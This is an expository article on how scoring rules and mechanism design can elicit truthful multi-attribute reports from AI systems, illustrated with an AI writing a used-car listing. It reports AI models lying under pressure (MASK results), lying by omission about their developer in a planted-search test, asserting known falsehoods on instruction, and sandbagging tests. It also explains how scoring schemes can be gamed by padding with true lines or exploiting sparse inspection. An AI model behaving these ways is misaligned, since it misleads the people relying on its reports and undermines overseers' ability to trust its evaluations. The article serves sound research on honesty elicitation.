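# Truthful reporting by AI systems that report several attributes at once

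## What a report on several attributes is, and what makes it truthful

An AI system that describes something usually reports several facts about it at once. A shopping assistant lists a laptop's features, a credit model lists the factors behind a refusal, and a chatbot's answer about a medicine may contain thirty separate claims. Someone then acts on the whole list. Statisticians and economists have good methods for getting a better-informed party to report a single number truthfully. Some of these methods fail for lists, because the party can report one item accurately while distorting or omitting another. Researchers study which methods still work for several numbers, and under what conditions.

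In the basic model, an AI knows a list of facts, t = (t₁, …, tₘ), one for each attribute. An attribute is any single fact that could be reported on its own. The AI sends a report, r = (r₁, …, rₘ), in which any entry may be blank, and a receiver reads the report and acts on it. A designer decides how the AI is rewarded for its report, what the AI can see, and which claims will be checked. The AI's reporting rule is the mapping from facts to reports. The designer can calculate this rule or, as with language models, train it by reward.

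### The used-car listing

A dealer has an AI write the online listing for a used car. The listing reports three attributes: mileage (80,000 miles), collision history (one front-end collision, since repaired) and comfort (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). The receiver is a buyer who has not seen the car. The designer is the website that hosts the listing, sets the rules and can order an inspection.

Some of these attributes can be verified more fully than others. Service records establish the mileage, and an insurer's database mostly establishes the accident history, but no document establishes whether the car is comfortable. The dealer earns more when the buyer thinks better of the car, and an AI that was instructed to sell, or trained with rewards for sales, will tend to write as if it had the same incentive.

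### Truthful and honest

A truthful statement matches the world, and an honest one matches what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for AI systems, and the car example shows that a statement can be one without the other. Suppose a previous owner wound the odometer back to 60,000 miles and the AI has no way of knowing. If it writes "60,000 miles", the statement is honest but false. Now suppose a clerical error in the insurer's database assigns another car's crash to this one, so that it appears to have had two accidents instead of one. If the AI believes the entry but writes "only one accident" to help the sale, the statement is dishonest but happens to be true.

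Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define truthfulness and honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer about a variable is truthful if it equals the variable's actual value. It is honest if no other value is more probable, given the AI's model of the world and what the AI has observed. They also prove that if the AI is in a position to work out the answer and is capable enough, its best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The two also coincide in the basic model above, because the AI knows t, but they can differ when the AI is unsure of something.

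Researchers disagree over whether to require AI systems to be truthful, saying only what is true, or honest, saying only what they believe. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness, partly because nobody then has to settle what it means for an AI to believe something. They also worry that strong incentives to say false things could produce a system that believes them and so passes every honesty test. Since no system is always right, their working standard is that an AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements it should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that tests of truthfulness mostly measure knowledge, so a better-informed model looks more honest even if it isn't. Both arguments seem right, but for different uses. A website that fines dealers for false listings only needs to know whether the listings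 are true, while anyone predicting what an AI will write when it has an incentive to lie needs to know whether it reports what it believes.

That second job requires measuring a model's beliefs separately from its statements, which MASK (short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) does. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with one value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers first give the model a prompt in which a false answer would serve some other goal. Separately, they ask it about the same proposition three times without that pressure, and for yes/no propositions they add two related questions. If these neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the value asserted in each answer, and a program compares the values. MASK counts a statement that differs from the belief as a lie, and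 a belief that differs from the facts as an inaccuracy. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The scenarios presuppose an intent to deceive, which the method does not test for.

None of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested in early 2025 was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more compute tended to be much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and somewhat less honest (−0.60). In the forum post announcing the work, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the team is confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, not that it falls.

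Those models are old now. On the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, scores range from about 42 to 96 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode scores 95.3. But the score is one minus the rate of lying, so it doesn't penalize a model for dodging the question, and about 25% to 35% of responses are dodges or cases with no stable belief. Newer models are also not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. It might well judge a dealer's request to round the comfort up that way.

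### Fabrication, exaggeration and omission

The AI can misreport the car in three ways. *Fabrication* is a false claim that somebody could check, such as "no accidents" when the car has been in a collision, or "60,000 miles" when the AI has service records that show a different mileage. *Exaggeration* is an inflated claim that nobody could check, such as rating the car's comfort at 0.8 when the AI believes it is 0.5. *Omission* is leaving out an attribute, in this case the collision.

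A seller who fabricates a claim risks being caught if someone looks it up. Exaggeration carries little risk, but a buyer who expects it will discount the claim. Omission is harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. Suppose a car listing reads: "80,000 miles. New front bumper and headlights. Comfort 0.5." Every line is true, but the listing omits the crash that destroyed the old bumper, and a buyer may well take the new one as a sign of a careful owner. A fact-checker working line by line would pass the listing. It would not count as a lie under MASK either, because Ren and colleagues deliberately restricted their test to explicit falsehoods.

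Language models do omit things in this way. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), describes a test that Anthropic ran on its own model. The testers told the model that it had a search tool whose results the user would not see, then planted fake results. In some runs the model lied by omission, specifically about Anthropic. Much like the dealer, the AI held a record that the reader could not see and that was awkward for its own side.

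No listing can mention everything, and buyers don't mind if one omits the tyre brand. Whether a blank line misleads depends on how the receiver reads it. If one car in five on the site has had a crash, a buyer who treats silence as no news will still put the chance at 20% for a car that has crashed. A buyer who knows that the AI had the accident record and could have printed it at no cost should treat the silence as bad news. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the AI a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would call its earlier statement misleading. This remedy suits conversation better than print, and it helps only if the AI answers direct questions truthfully.

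### One attribute with a score: the Brier score

For a single fact that will later come to light, the problem has a clean solution. Suppose the AI is unsure whether the car has had a collision and puts the probability at p. It reports a probability q. Later the insurer's record arrives, and x is 1 if there was a collision and 0 if there was not. The designer charges the AI a penalty of (q − x)². This is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950 for judging probability forecasts. The penalty that the AI expects, by its own lights, is

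p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p. So the AI does best by reporting exactly what it believes, whatever that is. A score with this property is a *proper* scoring rule.

With p = 0.3, the honest report of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.1 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and claiming certainty that there was no accident raises it to 0.30. This result depends on squaring the difference between q and x. If the penalty were the plain distance between them, the honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a flat "no accident" only 0.30, so the AI would gain by overclaiming. Giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one has a milder version of the same fault, because it makes "no accident" the best answer for every p below one half. That answer is honest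 in the sense of Friedl and colleagues, since it reports the likelier value, but the buyer can no longer tell a 5% risk from a 45% one.

The proof requires that the fact eventually become known and that the AI gain only from its score. In the used-car listing, the first condition fails for comfort, and the dealer's interest in the sale puts the second in doubt.

### One attribute without a score: cheap talk

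In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed party can still convey when both conditions fail. In their model of what economists call cheap talk, messages cost nothing to send, nobody can verify them, and the two sides want somewhat different things.

Suppose the car's comfort t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let a be the buyer's estimate of it after reading the listing. The buyer loses (a − t)², so the buyer does best when the estimate is correct. The AI loses (a − t − b)², so it does best when the buyer overestimates by b. If b = 0.12 and the car's comfort is 0.50, the AI does best when the buyer estimates 0.62.

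Exact figures cannot survive this. If the buyer took the figure at face value, the AI would write 0.62. A buyer who understood that would subtract 0.12, and the AI would then do better by adding more. What can survive is a coarse vocabulary, say "low" for comfort under some cut-off c and "high" above it. On reading "low" the buyer estimates the middle of the lower range, c/2, and on reading "high" the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. For the AI to have no reason to shift the boundary, it must be indifferent between the two words when the comfort is exactly c. Its ideal estimate there, c + 0.12, has to lie halfway between the buyer's two estimates:

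c + 0.12 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.26.

So "low" covers 0 to 0.26 and "high" covers everything else. The listing reduces the average squared error by 58% compared with no listing, but the buyer cannot use it to tell a car at 0.3 from one at 0.9.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general pattern, in which each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the bias. The lengths must add up to 1, so the bias limits how many intervals fit. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four and 0.12 allows two. At 0.25 or above, only one interval fits, so the report has only one possible value and carries no information.

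They also tested language models, which do not behave this way by default. Eight models played the AI's part over about 39,500 messages. In almost all of these, the model stated the true value plus its bias, reporting a comfort of 0.50 as 0.62, for example. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. This suggests that they can produce the strategic answer but don't give it by default.

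This is not very reassuring. A buyer who knows the offset can subtract it, but one who takes the listing at face value overestimates every car by exactly b. The buyer in the experiment was a statistical estimator that had already learned to correct for the offset, so vagueness would have lost the models money. Hasani Balyani and colleagues concede that they cannot say what the same models would do if vagueness earned them more. It is still safer to assume that an AI trained by reward to sell cars will report in Crawford–Sobel intervals.

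### What changes with more attributes

When a report covers several attributes, the AI can offset a harmful lie about one with harmless truths about others. Suppose the website gives an "accurate listing" badge to any listing with at least 90% of its lines correct. A three-line listing that denies the accident scores 67% and gets no badge. If the AI adds seven true lines about details such as the colour and the number of doors, the listing scores 90% and gets the badge with the same lie in it. Giving each line its own Brier score would remove this way of offsetting a lie, again provided that the AI gains only from the score.

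When inspections are limited, reporting more attributes also makes each one less likely to be checked. Suppose a false mileage earns the dealer an extra $600 and the website fines $1,000 for any falsehood it finds. If mileage were the only line and the site inspected every listing, the lie would lose money. If the listing has three lines and the site inspects one at random, the expected fine drops to $333 and the lie is profitable. Leaving comfort out of the draw, since no inspector can verify it, raises the expected fine to $500, which is still less than the $600 gain. If the site instead chooses which line to inspect by looking at the listing, the AI may be able to influence that choice through what it writes.

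The buyer can infer one attribute from another. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody records sunshine, so nobody can check an answer about it directly, but sunshine affects the other three, and a good reasoner can estimate it from them. A buyer can use the new bumper in the same way. If 60% of cars with a past collision have a new front bumper and only 5% of the others do, a buyer who starts from a 20% chance of a collision should move to 75% after reading that the bumper is new. The true sentence about the bumper reassured a trusting buyer, but it makes a collision likely to a buyer who knows these figures, so an AI that gains from hiding the crash has a reason to leave out the bumper too.

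## Scoring several attributes at once

The Brier score gets an AI to report its true belief about one fact. To do the same for a list of attributes, a designer can score each one separately and add the scores. This works if every attribute is eventually revealed and the AI cares only about its score. Even then, the designer learns nothing from the total about how the attributes are related, and this method can give the AI very little reason to gather information.

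### Adding up separate scores

Suppose a listing covers m yes-or-no attributes. The AI believes that attribute i is present with probability pᵢ and reports qᵢ, and the designer charges it the Brier penalty for that attribute, multiplied by any positive weight wᵢ. The total penalty that the AI expects is the sum, over all m attributes, of

wᵢ[(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

Each report appears in only one term of this sum, so the AI does best by setting every qᵢ equal to pᵢ. The argument works for any proper scores, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the attributes are related. Researchers call such a score separable. Hu and Kash (2025) use weighted sums of this kind in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* and note that the weights do not change the honest report.

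The designer has to decide how to score an attribute that the AI leaves blank. If a blank carries no penalty, the AI will leave out everything it is unsure of, since even an honest report of a 30% collision risk has an expected penalty of 0.21. One remedy is to score a blank as a report of the base rate. If one car in five has had a collision, a blank counts as 20%, and an AI that believes 30% has an expected penalty of 0.22 for leaving the attribute blank, slightly more than the 0.21 for reporting its true belief.

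### Beliefs about combinations

Suppose the gearbox and the clutch each have a 50% chance of being faulty, and the buyer can afford to repair one but not both. The buyer needs to know the chance that both are faulty, which can't be worked out from the two separate figures. If the only possible cause is a leak that would ruin both parts, the chance is 50%. If the faults are independent, it is 25%. If a mechanic has heard a noise that means exactly one of the parts is faulty, it is zero. In all three cases the honest report is (0.5, 0.5) and the Brier penalties add up to 0.5.

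The probability that two attributes both hold is at most the smaller of their separate probabilities and at least their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). If each probability is 90%, the joint probability is between 80% and 90%, which is probably close enough for most buyers. The separate probabilities narrow the range least when both are near 50%.

The designer can fill the gap by asking for the chance of both faults as a third item and scoring it separately. If the AI believes the faults are independent, its expected penalty is 0.1875 for reporting 0.25 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. For two attributes, the chance of each fault and the chance of both describe the AI's beliefs completely. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same method covers any finite set of outcomes. The designer defines a variable for each possible outcome that equals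 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The mean of that variable is the outcome's probability, so the AI can report a full joint belief as a list of means.

The list gets long quickly, though. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations and so need 1,023 numbers. Asking about every pair takes 45 questions on top of the original ten. A designer will usually do better to ask about the few combinations the buyer would act on, such as the chance that repairs will cost more than $2,000 in total.

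### Quantities with no score of their own

A buyer may also want to know how uncertain next year's repair bill is. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. No proper score exists for a report of the variance alone.

To see why, suppose such a score existed. An AI that is certain the bill will be $0 should report a variance of zero, and so should an AI that is certain it will be $1,000. Now take an AI that thinks the two bills equally likely. For any report, its expected score is the average of the two certain AIs' expected scores. Zero is the best report for each of them, so it is also the best report for this AI. But the true variance is not zero, because either bill would be $500 from the mean. The variance fails a general condition that Frongillo and Kash (2018) give in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* and credit to Osband: if the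 same report is correct for two beliefs, it must also be correct for every mixture of them. The mean meets this condition.

The designer can still elicit the variance by asking for both the mean of the bill and the mean of its square, scoring each by squared error, and subtracting the square of the first from the second. With the bill in thousands of dollars, the uncertain AI reports 0.5 for both, which gives a variance of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, or a standard deviation of $500. When the mean is large compared with the spread, a small error in the reported mean square can cause a large error in the variance. If the expected bill is $10,000 and the standard deviation is still $500, the mean square is 100.25, and reporting it 1% too high makes the variance look five times as large as it is.

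Frongillo and Kash define the *elicitation complexity* of a quantity as the smallest number of values that the AI must report, under a proper score, for the designer to calculate the quantity. The mean has complexity 1. The square of the mean fails Osband's condition, but it also has complexity 1 because the designer can square a reported mean. The variance has complexity 2. The average bill in the worst 5% of cases, which banks call expected shortfall, also has no proper score alone and must be reported with one other figure.

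This definition needs a restriction, because a single real number can encode any amount of information. An AI could report 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.5205 by alternating their digits, and with enough digits it could report its entire belief. Every attribute would then have complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash mostly rule this out by allowing only *identifiable* reports, for which some formula in the report and the outcome averages to zero exactly when the report is right. For the mean, the formula is the outcome minus the report. Under this restriction, they prove that the variance needs exactly two numbers.

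The designer can also get around the problem by observing the outcome more than once. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2 equals the variance on average. The designer can then ask for the variance directly and score the report by its squared distance from (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2, which reduces the complexity to 1. However, one car has only one repair bill next year. The designer could use two cars of the same model, but their bills may not be independent, because both may depend on a design flaw that the AI is unsure about. If the two bills always match, their difference is zero, so the AI's best report is zero however uncertain the bill is.

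The weights can also matter when the designer asks for the ingredients of a quantity. The proof for separable scores assumes that the AI can report any combination of values, but an AI with a simplified model of the world may be unable to. Suppose it predicts the number of repairs next year with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance always equals the mean. The true mean is 2 and the true variance is 4, so the mean square is 8. If the designer scores only the mean, the best-fitting model has a variance of 2. Scoring only the mean square gives a variance of 2.37, and equal weights give 2.36. All three are well below 4, and the closest comes from giving the mean no weight. Hu and Kash found the same pattern in simulations, where the estimate moved steadily in one direction as they raised a weight, and the best setting was often to make one of the weights zero. In the repair example,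 giving the mean no weight also makes the model's expected number of repairs 2.37 instead of 2.

### When finding out takes effort

In the cases so far, the AI already has the information it reports. But an AI writing a listing may first have to search service records or compare photographs, and its operator or its training may penalise the time this takes. A proper score makes the AI report honestly whatever it finds, but may not raise its expected score enough to make the search worthwhile. If scores could be arbitrarily large, the designer could strengthen the incentive to search by multiplying every score by a thousand. Li and colleagues study what happens when the score must stay between 0 and 1. In their model, the AI chooses whether to make an effort and learns something only if it does. The designer chooses the proper score under which effort raises the AI's expected score the most.

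For one yes-or-no attribute with even odds, the best score gives the AI 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one, so an AI with no idea expects 1/2. Effort that reveals the answer then raises the AI's expected score by 0.5. Under a Brier score turned into a reward, 1 − (q − x)², the same effort adds only 0.25, because an AI that knows nothing can already expect 0.75. The gap is proportionally much larger when effort reveals little. If effort only moves the AI's belief from 50% to either 45% or 55%, it adds 0.05 under the simple score and 0.0025 under the Brier reward. Li and colleagues prove that whenever the best possible gain is c, the Brier reward may give as little as c². However, the designer can use the Brier reward without knowing the base rate, and they show that no other score with that advantage does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

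Now suppose the listing has ten such attributes and effort reveals one of them at random. The obvious method is to average the ten scores. Without effort, the AI expects 0.5. With effort, it gets 1 on one attribute and expects 0.5 on each of the other nine, so its expected average rises by only 0.05, to 0.55. If the designer instead scores only the attribute that the AI is surest of, the AI expects 0.5 without effort and gets 1 with it. Effort then raises its expected score by 0.5, ten times as much, though the maximum score is the same under both methods.

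Li and colleagues call this a max-over-separate score. In their example, effort reveals each of n attributes independently with probability 1/n, so it sometimes reveals nothing. With ten attributes, effort raises the expected score by 0.05 under averaging and by about 0.33 under max-over-separate. With a hundred, the figures are 0.005 and 0.32. Scoring one attribute chosen at random doesn't help, because it gives the same expected score as averaging.

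The AI's own report decides which attribute counts, and the AI does best by leading the designer to the attribute on which it really expects to score highest. Suppose it knows about the gearbox and is ignorant about the clutch. If it pretended to be sure about the clutch, the designer would score it on the clutch, where it expects only 1/2. In an equivalent version, the AI explicitly names the attribute to be scored.

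When base rates differ, the AI scores highest when it correctly reports something surprising. Suppose 5% of cars have a certain defect. Under the version of the score for differing base rates, an AI that does not look has an expected score of 0.5. An AI that looks gets about 0.53 for correctly reporting that the defect is absent and 1 for correctly reporting that it is present. Li and colleagues designed their scores for students who mark each other's homework, where the equivalent is spotting a rare mistake. A used-car buyer would probably also want rare defects to count most.

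Max-over-separate is the best possible score when the beliefs that effort can lead to are spread symmetrically around the starting belief. In other cases it gives at least one eighth of the best possible incentive, even if the attributes are correlated. The worst-case loss from averaging grows in proportion to the number of attributes. The designer needs to know the base rates to use max-over-separate, but errors of a few percentage points do little harm. By the paper's formula, about 2,100 past cars are enough to estimate ten base rates to within five points with 95% confidence.

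The incentive also depends on what the designer asks. Suppose a car's resale value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is almost always 0.49 or 0.51, with a 1% chance of being 0 or 1. If the designer asks for the expected value, learning the exact figure raises the AI's expected score by only about 0.015. If the designer asks whether the value is above one half, learning the figure raises the expected score by 0.5. Li and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the loss from asking only for the expected value has no upper limit.

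Max-over-separate has a serious weakness for truthful listings. An AI that is certain about the gearbox gets its full score from that attribute and loses nothing by misreporting the other nine. The score is proper only in the weak sense that honesty is never worse than lying. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper score, under which any misreport lowers the expected score, solves this formally. But the penalty is small. If 5% of the total comes from the average of ten Brier rewards, an AI that reports a 50% risk as 10% loses 0.0008. That would deter an AI whose only incentive is its score, but not one that gains anything noticeable from the sale.

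### Effort spread over several attributes

Max-over-separate also gives an AI no reason to keep investigating once it is sure of one attribute. That does no harm if a single effort reveals everything there is to learn, but usually the AI can choose which records to open. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) models this choice. Each attribute has two equally likely values. Looking into attribute i takes effort cᵢ and reveals its value with probability pᵢ, and nothing otherwise. The designer can give a total reward of at most 1 and wants the AI to look into the most valuable set of attributes.

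For a single attribute that costs c to look at, where looking reveals the answer with probability p, the designer needs a budget of 2c/p. The AI gets 2c/p for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and c/p for admitting that it does not know. If it looks, its expected payment is c/p + c, which leaves c/p after the cost of looking, the same as it gets for not looking. With any smaller budget, the AI would do better by not looking.

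With many attributes, the designer can save budget by using a *truncated* score, which adds up the separate scores, shifts the total by a fixed amount and cuts it off at 0 and 1. Suppose a listing has 100 attributes and looking into each one has a 10% chance of revealing the answer. Under averaging, a right call adds only 0.005 to the score for saying "don't know", because the designer must leave room for 100 right calls. But an honest AI that looks into everything will make about ten right calls and almost never more than 20. The designer can therefore start the score at 0.5, add 0.025 for each right call, subtract 0.025 for each wrong one and cut the total off at 0 and 1. This makes looking into an attribute worth nearly five times as much, and the upper limit affects fewer than one listing in a thousand.

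The starting point matters because truncation can make a proper score improper. If the designer started the AI at 0 and made each call worth 0.05, wrong answers could not lower the score below 0. An AI that knew nothing could then guess all 100 attributes and expect a score of about 0.2. Starting in the middle removes this advantage, because a string of wrong guesses lowers the score as much as an equal string of right ones raises it.

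Truncation works less well when discoveries are rare and take a lot of work, because the total then varies too much from one listing to the next. Hartline and colleagues propose a *threshold* score for these cases. The designer names a set of attributes and a target number of right calls. Any wrong call reduces the score to 0. With no wrong calls, an AI gets 1 if it reaches the target and 1/2ʲ if it falls short by j right calls. If the target is three, it gets 1/8 for no right calls, 1/4 for one and 1/2 for two. Each partial score equals the AI's chance of reaching the target by guessing the remaining answers, so it gains nothing by guessing.

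Suppose looking into an attribute has a cost of 0.044 and succeeds 10% of the time. Getting the AI to look into one such attribute takes 88% of the budget. If the designer averages the scores of two of them, looking into either is worth 0.025 to the AI, so it looks into neither. With a threshold score and a target of one, looking into the first is worth 0.05. Looking into the second adds 0.045, since it helps only if the first search found nothing. Both values exceed the cost, but a third search would add only 0.0405, so the AI looks into two attributes.

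Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of these two scores always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value. That fraction is too small to usefully predict how well the scores would work, but it does not get worse as the number of attributes grows, whereas the guarantee for averaging does. They also show that a truncated score with 11 times the budget does at least as well as a designer with the original budget who could watch the AI work. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general, which is a reason to settle for simple scores. All of these guarantees assume that the attributes are independent and that looking reveals either the whole answer or nothing. An AI that reads a service history usually gets only partial answers, and learns about several attributes at once.

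### The number of dimensions

A longer list of attributes could also make honesty more fragile. The preprint *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) examines a version of this problem in AI oversight. The AI reports a single number for how much better informed it is than a public baseline, and the designer scores this report against an outcome with d dimensions. Lovén uses the pseudospherical family of scores, with a setting p between d and d + 1.

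Within this family, honest reporting is the best strategy for every d, whatever the AI's level of information. Lovén describes this result as classical. For small misreports, the loss grows with the square of the misreport. However, the safety margin against misreports in which the AI overstates or understates its precision by a fixed proportion depends on d. Lovén calculates R, the ratio of a term that works against stability to a term that supports it, and calls the condition that R is always below 1 "True-KL₀".

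For d = 2, 3 and 4, the condition holds at every setting, with R at most 0.7324. For d = 5, it holds up to p = 5.5718 and fails from p = 5.5750. For d = 6 and 7, it fails at every setting Lovén sampled, and Lovén conjectures that it also fails for all higher dimensions. The proofs, which Lovén labels as computer-assisted, rely partly on numerical calculations whose error estimates are not rigorous.

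Honesty remains optimal in every dimension, even when R is above 1, and d counts the dimensions of the outcome, while the report is a single number throughout. The result therefore does not imply that designers should score at most four attributes. Lovén suggests that designers who need the margin should score fewer aggregate dimensions or use a different family of scores.

Separable Brier scores have no such boundary, but if the total penalty is capped, each attribute counts for less as the list grows. Suppose the AI reports a 30% collision risk as 10%. If the collision is the only attribute and the largest possible penalty is 1, the misreport raises the AI's expected penalty by 0.04. With ten equally weighted attributes under the same cap, the increase is 0.004, and with a hundred it is 0.0004.

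## When the AI has a stake in how its report is used

An AI that earns something when the car sells may gain more from a misreport than it loses in score. To get a truthful report, the designer has to offset what the AI gains from the resulting decision, usually by attaching a payment (or a training reward) to each possible report. Suitable payments exist under a simple condition when the AI has one private fact to report, but the condition is stricter when it has several. A designer who checks the AI's incentives to misreport one pair at a time can miss a violation of the stricter condition.

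### One private fact

Suppose the website displays each car with a prominence between 0 and 1 that depends on the comfort the AI reports. Prominence a earns the AI t × a, where t is the true comfort, because people who come to see a comfortable car are more likely to buy it. If prominence were free, the AI would report whatever comfort got the most of it. Now let the website set the prominence equal to the reported comfort r and charge a fee of r²/2. The AI's payoff is

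tr − r²/2 = t²/2 − (r − t)²/2,

so it does best by reporting r = t. The last term is a squared penalty like the one in the Brier score, even though nobody ever checks the comfort.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, explain the resemblance. With scores and with fees alike, each report gives the AI a payoff that is a straight-line function of what it privately knows. Truth is optimal exactly when these lines are tangents to a convex curve, which here is t²/2. From this they recover a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson. If f(t) is the outcome for a fact t, a fee that makes truth optimal exists exactly when f never falls as t rises. Up to a constant, the fee is

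t f(t) − ∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds.

If the website gives less prominence to more comfortable cars, no fee can make truthful reporting the AI's best choice in every case. Suppose the website gave full prominence to cars with a comfort of 0.2 and none to cars with a comfort of 0.8. If the fee for prominence were above 0.2, the AI would avoid it by reporting a comfort of 0.8 for a car with 0.2. If the fee were 0.2 or less, the AI would gain at least 0.6 by reporting a comfort of 0.2 for a car with 0.8.

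The method also works only if the AI values prominence more when a car is more comfortable. If a dealer earned the same from prominence however comfortable the car was, the AI would weigh the fee the same way each time and give every car the same report.

### Several private facts

Now suppose the website ranks cars on an economy page and a performance page. The car is ordinary, economical or fast, which gives the types (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The AI earns $100 for each place an economical car gains on the economy page and $100 for each place a fast car gains on the performance page. It earns nothing for any other place gained.

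The website leaves a car reported as ordinary where it is, an outcome of (0,0). It moves a car reported as economical up one place on the economy page and three on the performance page, or (1,3). It moves a car reported as fast down three places on the economy page and up one on the performance page, or (−3,1). Before any payments, the AI gains the following, in hundreds of dollars:

| True type | Reports "ordinary" | Reports "economical" | Reports "fast" |
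|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economical | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Fast | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Take any two types t and t′. Truth has to beat the lie in both directions, and adding the two conditions cancels the payments, which leaves

(t − t′) · (f(t) − f(t′)) ≥ 0.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The left side is 1 for ordinary and economical, 1 for ordinary and fast, and 2 for economical and fast. All three pairs pass, so the designer could find payments for any two of these types if those were the only two.

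The designer cannot set payments that make the AI report all three kinds of car truthfully. To stop the AI from calling a fast car economical, the website must pay at least $200 more for "fast" than for "economical". To stop it from calling an economical car ordinary, the website can pay at most $100 less for "economical" than for "ordinary". So "fast" must pay at least $100 more than "ordinary". But an ordinary car earns nothing from either page, so the AI will call it fast and collect the difference.

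To detect this, the designer has to go round a cycle of types, each reporting the next, and add up what the AI loses at each step before payments:

Σ tₖ · (f(tₖ) − f(tₖ₊₁)) ≥ 0.

The sum from ordinary to economical to fast and back is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. In the other direction, from ordinary to fast to economical and back, it is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. Payments cancel around any cycle, so no payment schedule can make up the shortfall. Economists call the requirement that no cycle have a negative sum *cyclical monotonicity*. In 1987 Jean-Charles Rochet showed that it is sufficient as well as necessary.

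*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives a proof that also constructs the payments. A type's gain from imitating another is how much more it values the other type's outcome than that type does. The designer gives each type a truthful payoff equal to the largest total gain along any chain of imitations that starts with it. This total is finite if no cycle of imitations has a positive total gain, since repeating such a cycle would raise the total without limit. No single lie then beats the truth, because the truthful payoff already accounts for every chain that begins with that lie.

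In the example, moving economical cars up two places on the performance page instead of three raises the sum from −1 to 0, which is enough for suitable payments to exist. The website charges $100 for the report "economical" and nothing for the others, so the truthful payoffs are $0 for ordinary and economical cars and $100 for fast ones. For a given rule, a linear program can determine whether such payments exist without listing the cycles.

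Adding more types would not necessarily have exposed the original fault. All three outcomes follow the formula (t₁ − 3t₂, 3t₁ + t₂), and under it the pairwise test for any two types equals the squared distance between them, which is never negative. The fault is that economy raises a car's place on the performance page by three, while speed lowers its place on the economy page by three. For a smooth rule over a continuous range of types, these two cross effects must be equal, because Frongillo and Kash's general condition for several facts requires the outcome to be the slope of a convex function. If each page's ranking depends only on its own attribute, both cross effects are zero and Myerson's test for each attribute is enough. Checking pairs is also enough when the rule has finitely many outcomes and the possible types fill a convex region. Saks and Yu proved this theorem, and Frongillo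 and Kash give a new proof.

### When capability and aims are both private

An AI's own abilities and aims can also be private facts, and Bergemann and colleagues apply the cycle test to them. The designer commits in advance to rewards or permissions that depend on the AI's report. A report here is any behaviour before deployment that the designer responds to, including performance on a test, so an AI that deliberately does badly on a test ("sandbagging") is misreporting. Because the AI acts after reporting, it can lie and then also disobey. The cycle test therefore has to value each false report by assuming that the AI then takes whichever action is best for it.

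Their central assumption is that an AI can hide a capability but cannot fake one. This rules out some lies, and therefore some cycles. Suppose the website accepts the report "fast" only with a certified lap time, which only a fast car can produce. The AI can no longer call an ordinary car fast, though it can still call a fast car ordinary. This breaks the cycle that summed to −1. The original rule now works if the website pays $100 for "fast" and charges $100 for "economical".

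The assumption is reasonable for a lap time but less safe for a written test whose answers a model may have seen in training. It doesn't protect against false reports about aims. In another of the paper's examples, AIs differ only in their bias, and any of them can send any report about its own bias.

In general, the designer still faces two kinds of private information and a large set of cycles. The problem becomes much easier if bias is a known function of capability, because one number then describes both. In the paper's sandbagging example, the ideal action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI wants to exceed the ideal action by a bias b but cannot exceed its capability c. The designer sees a test score and then sets a cap on the action, such as a spending limit. If the designer knew c, the best cap would be 1 − b or c, whichever is lower. The cycle test reduces to requiring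 that the cap never fall as the score rises.

Suppose more capable AIs are less biased, with b = 0.5 − 0.4c. An AI with a capability of 0.8 should get a cap of 0.80, and one with a capability of 1 should get 0.90. The designer does as well as if it could see everything, because the stronger AI has no reason to hide its ability and the weaker one cannot reach the higher score.

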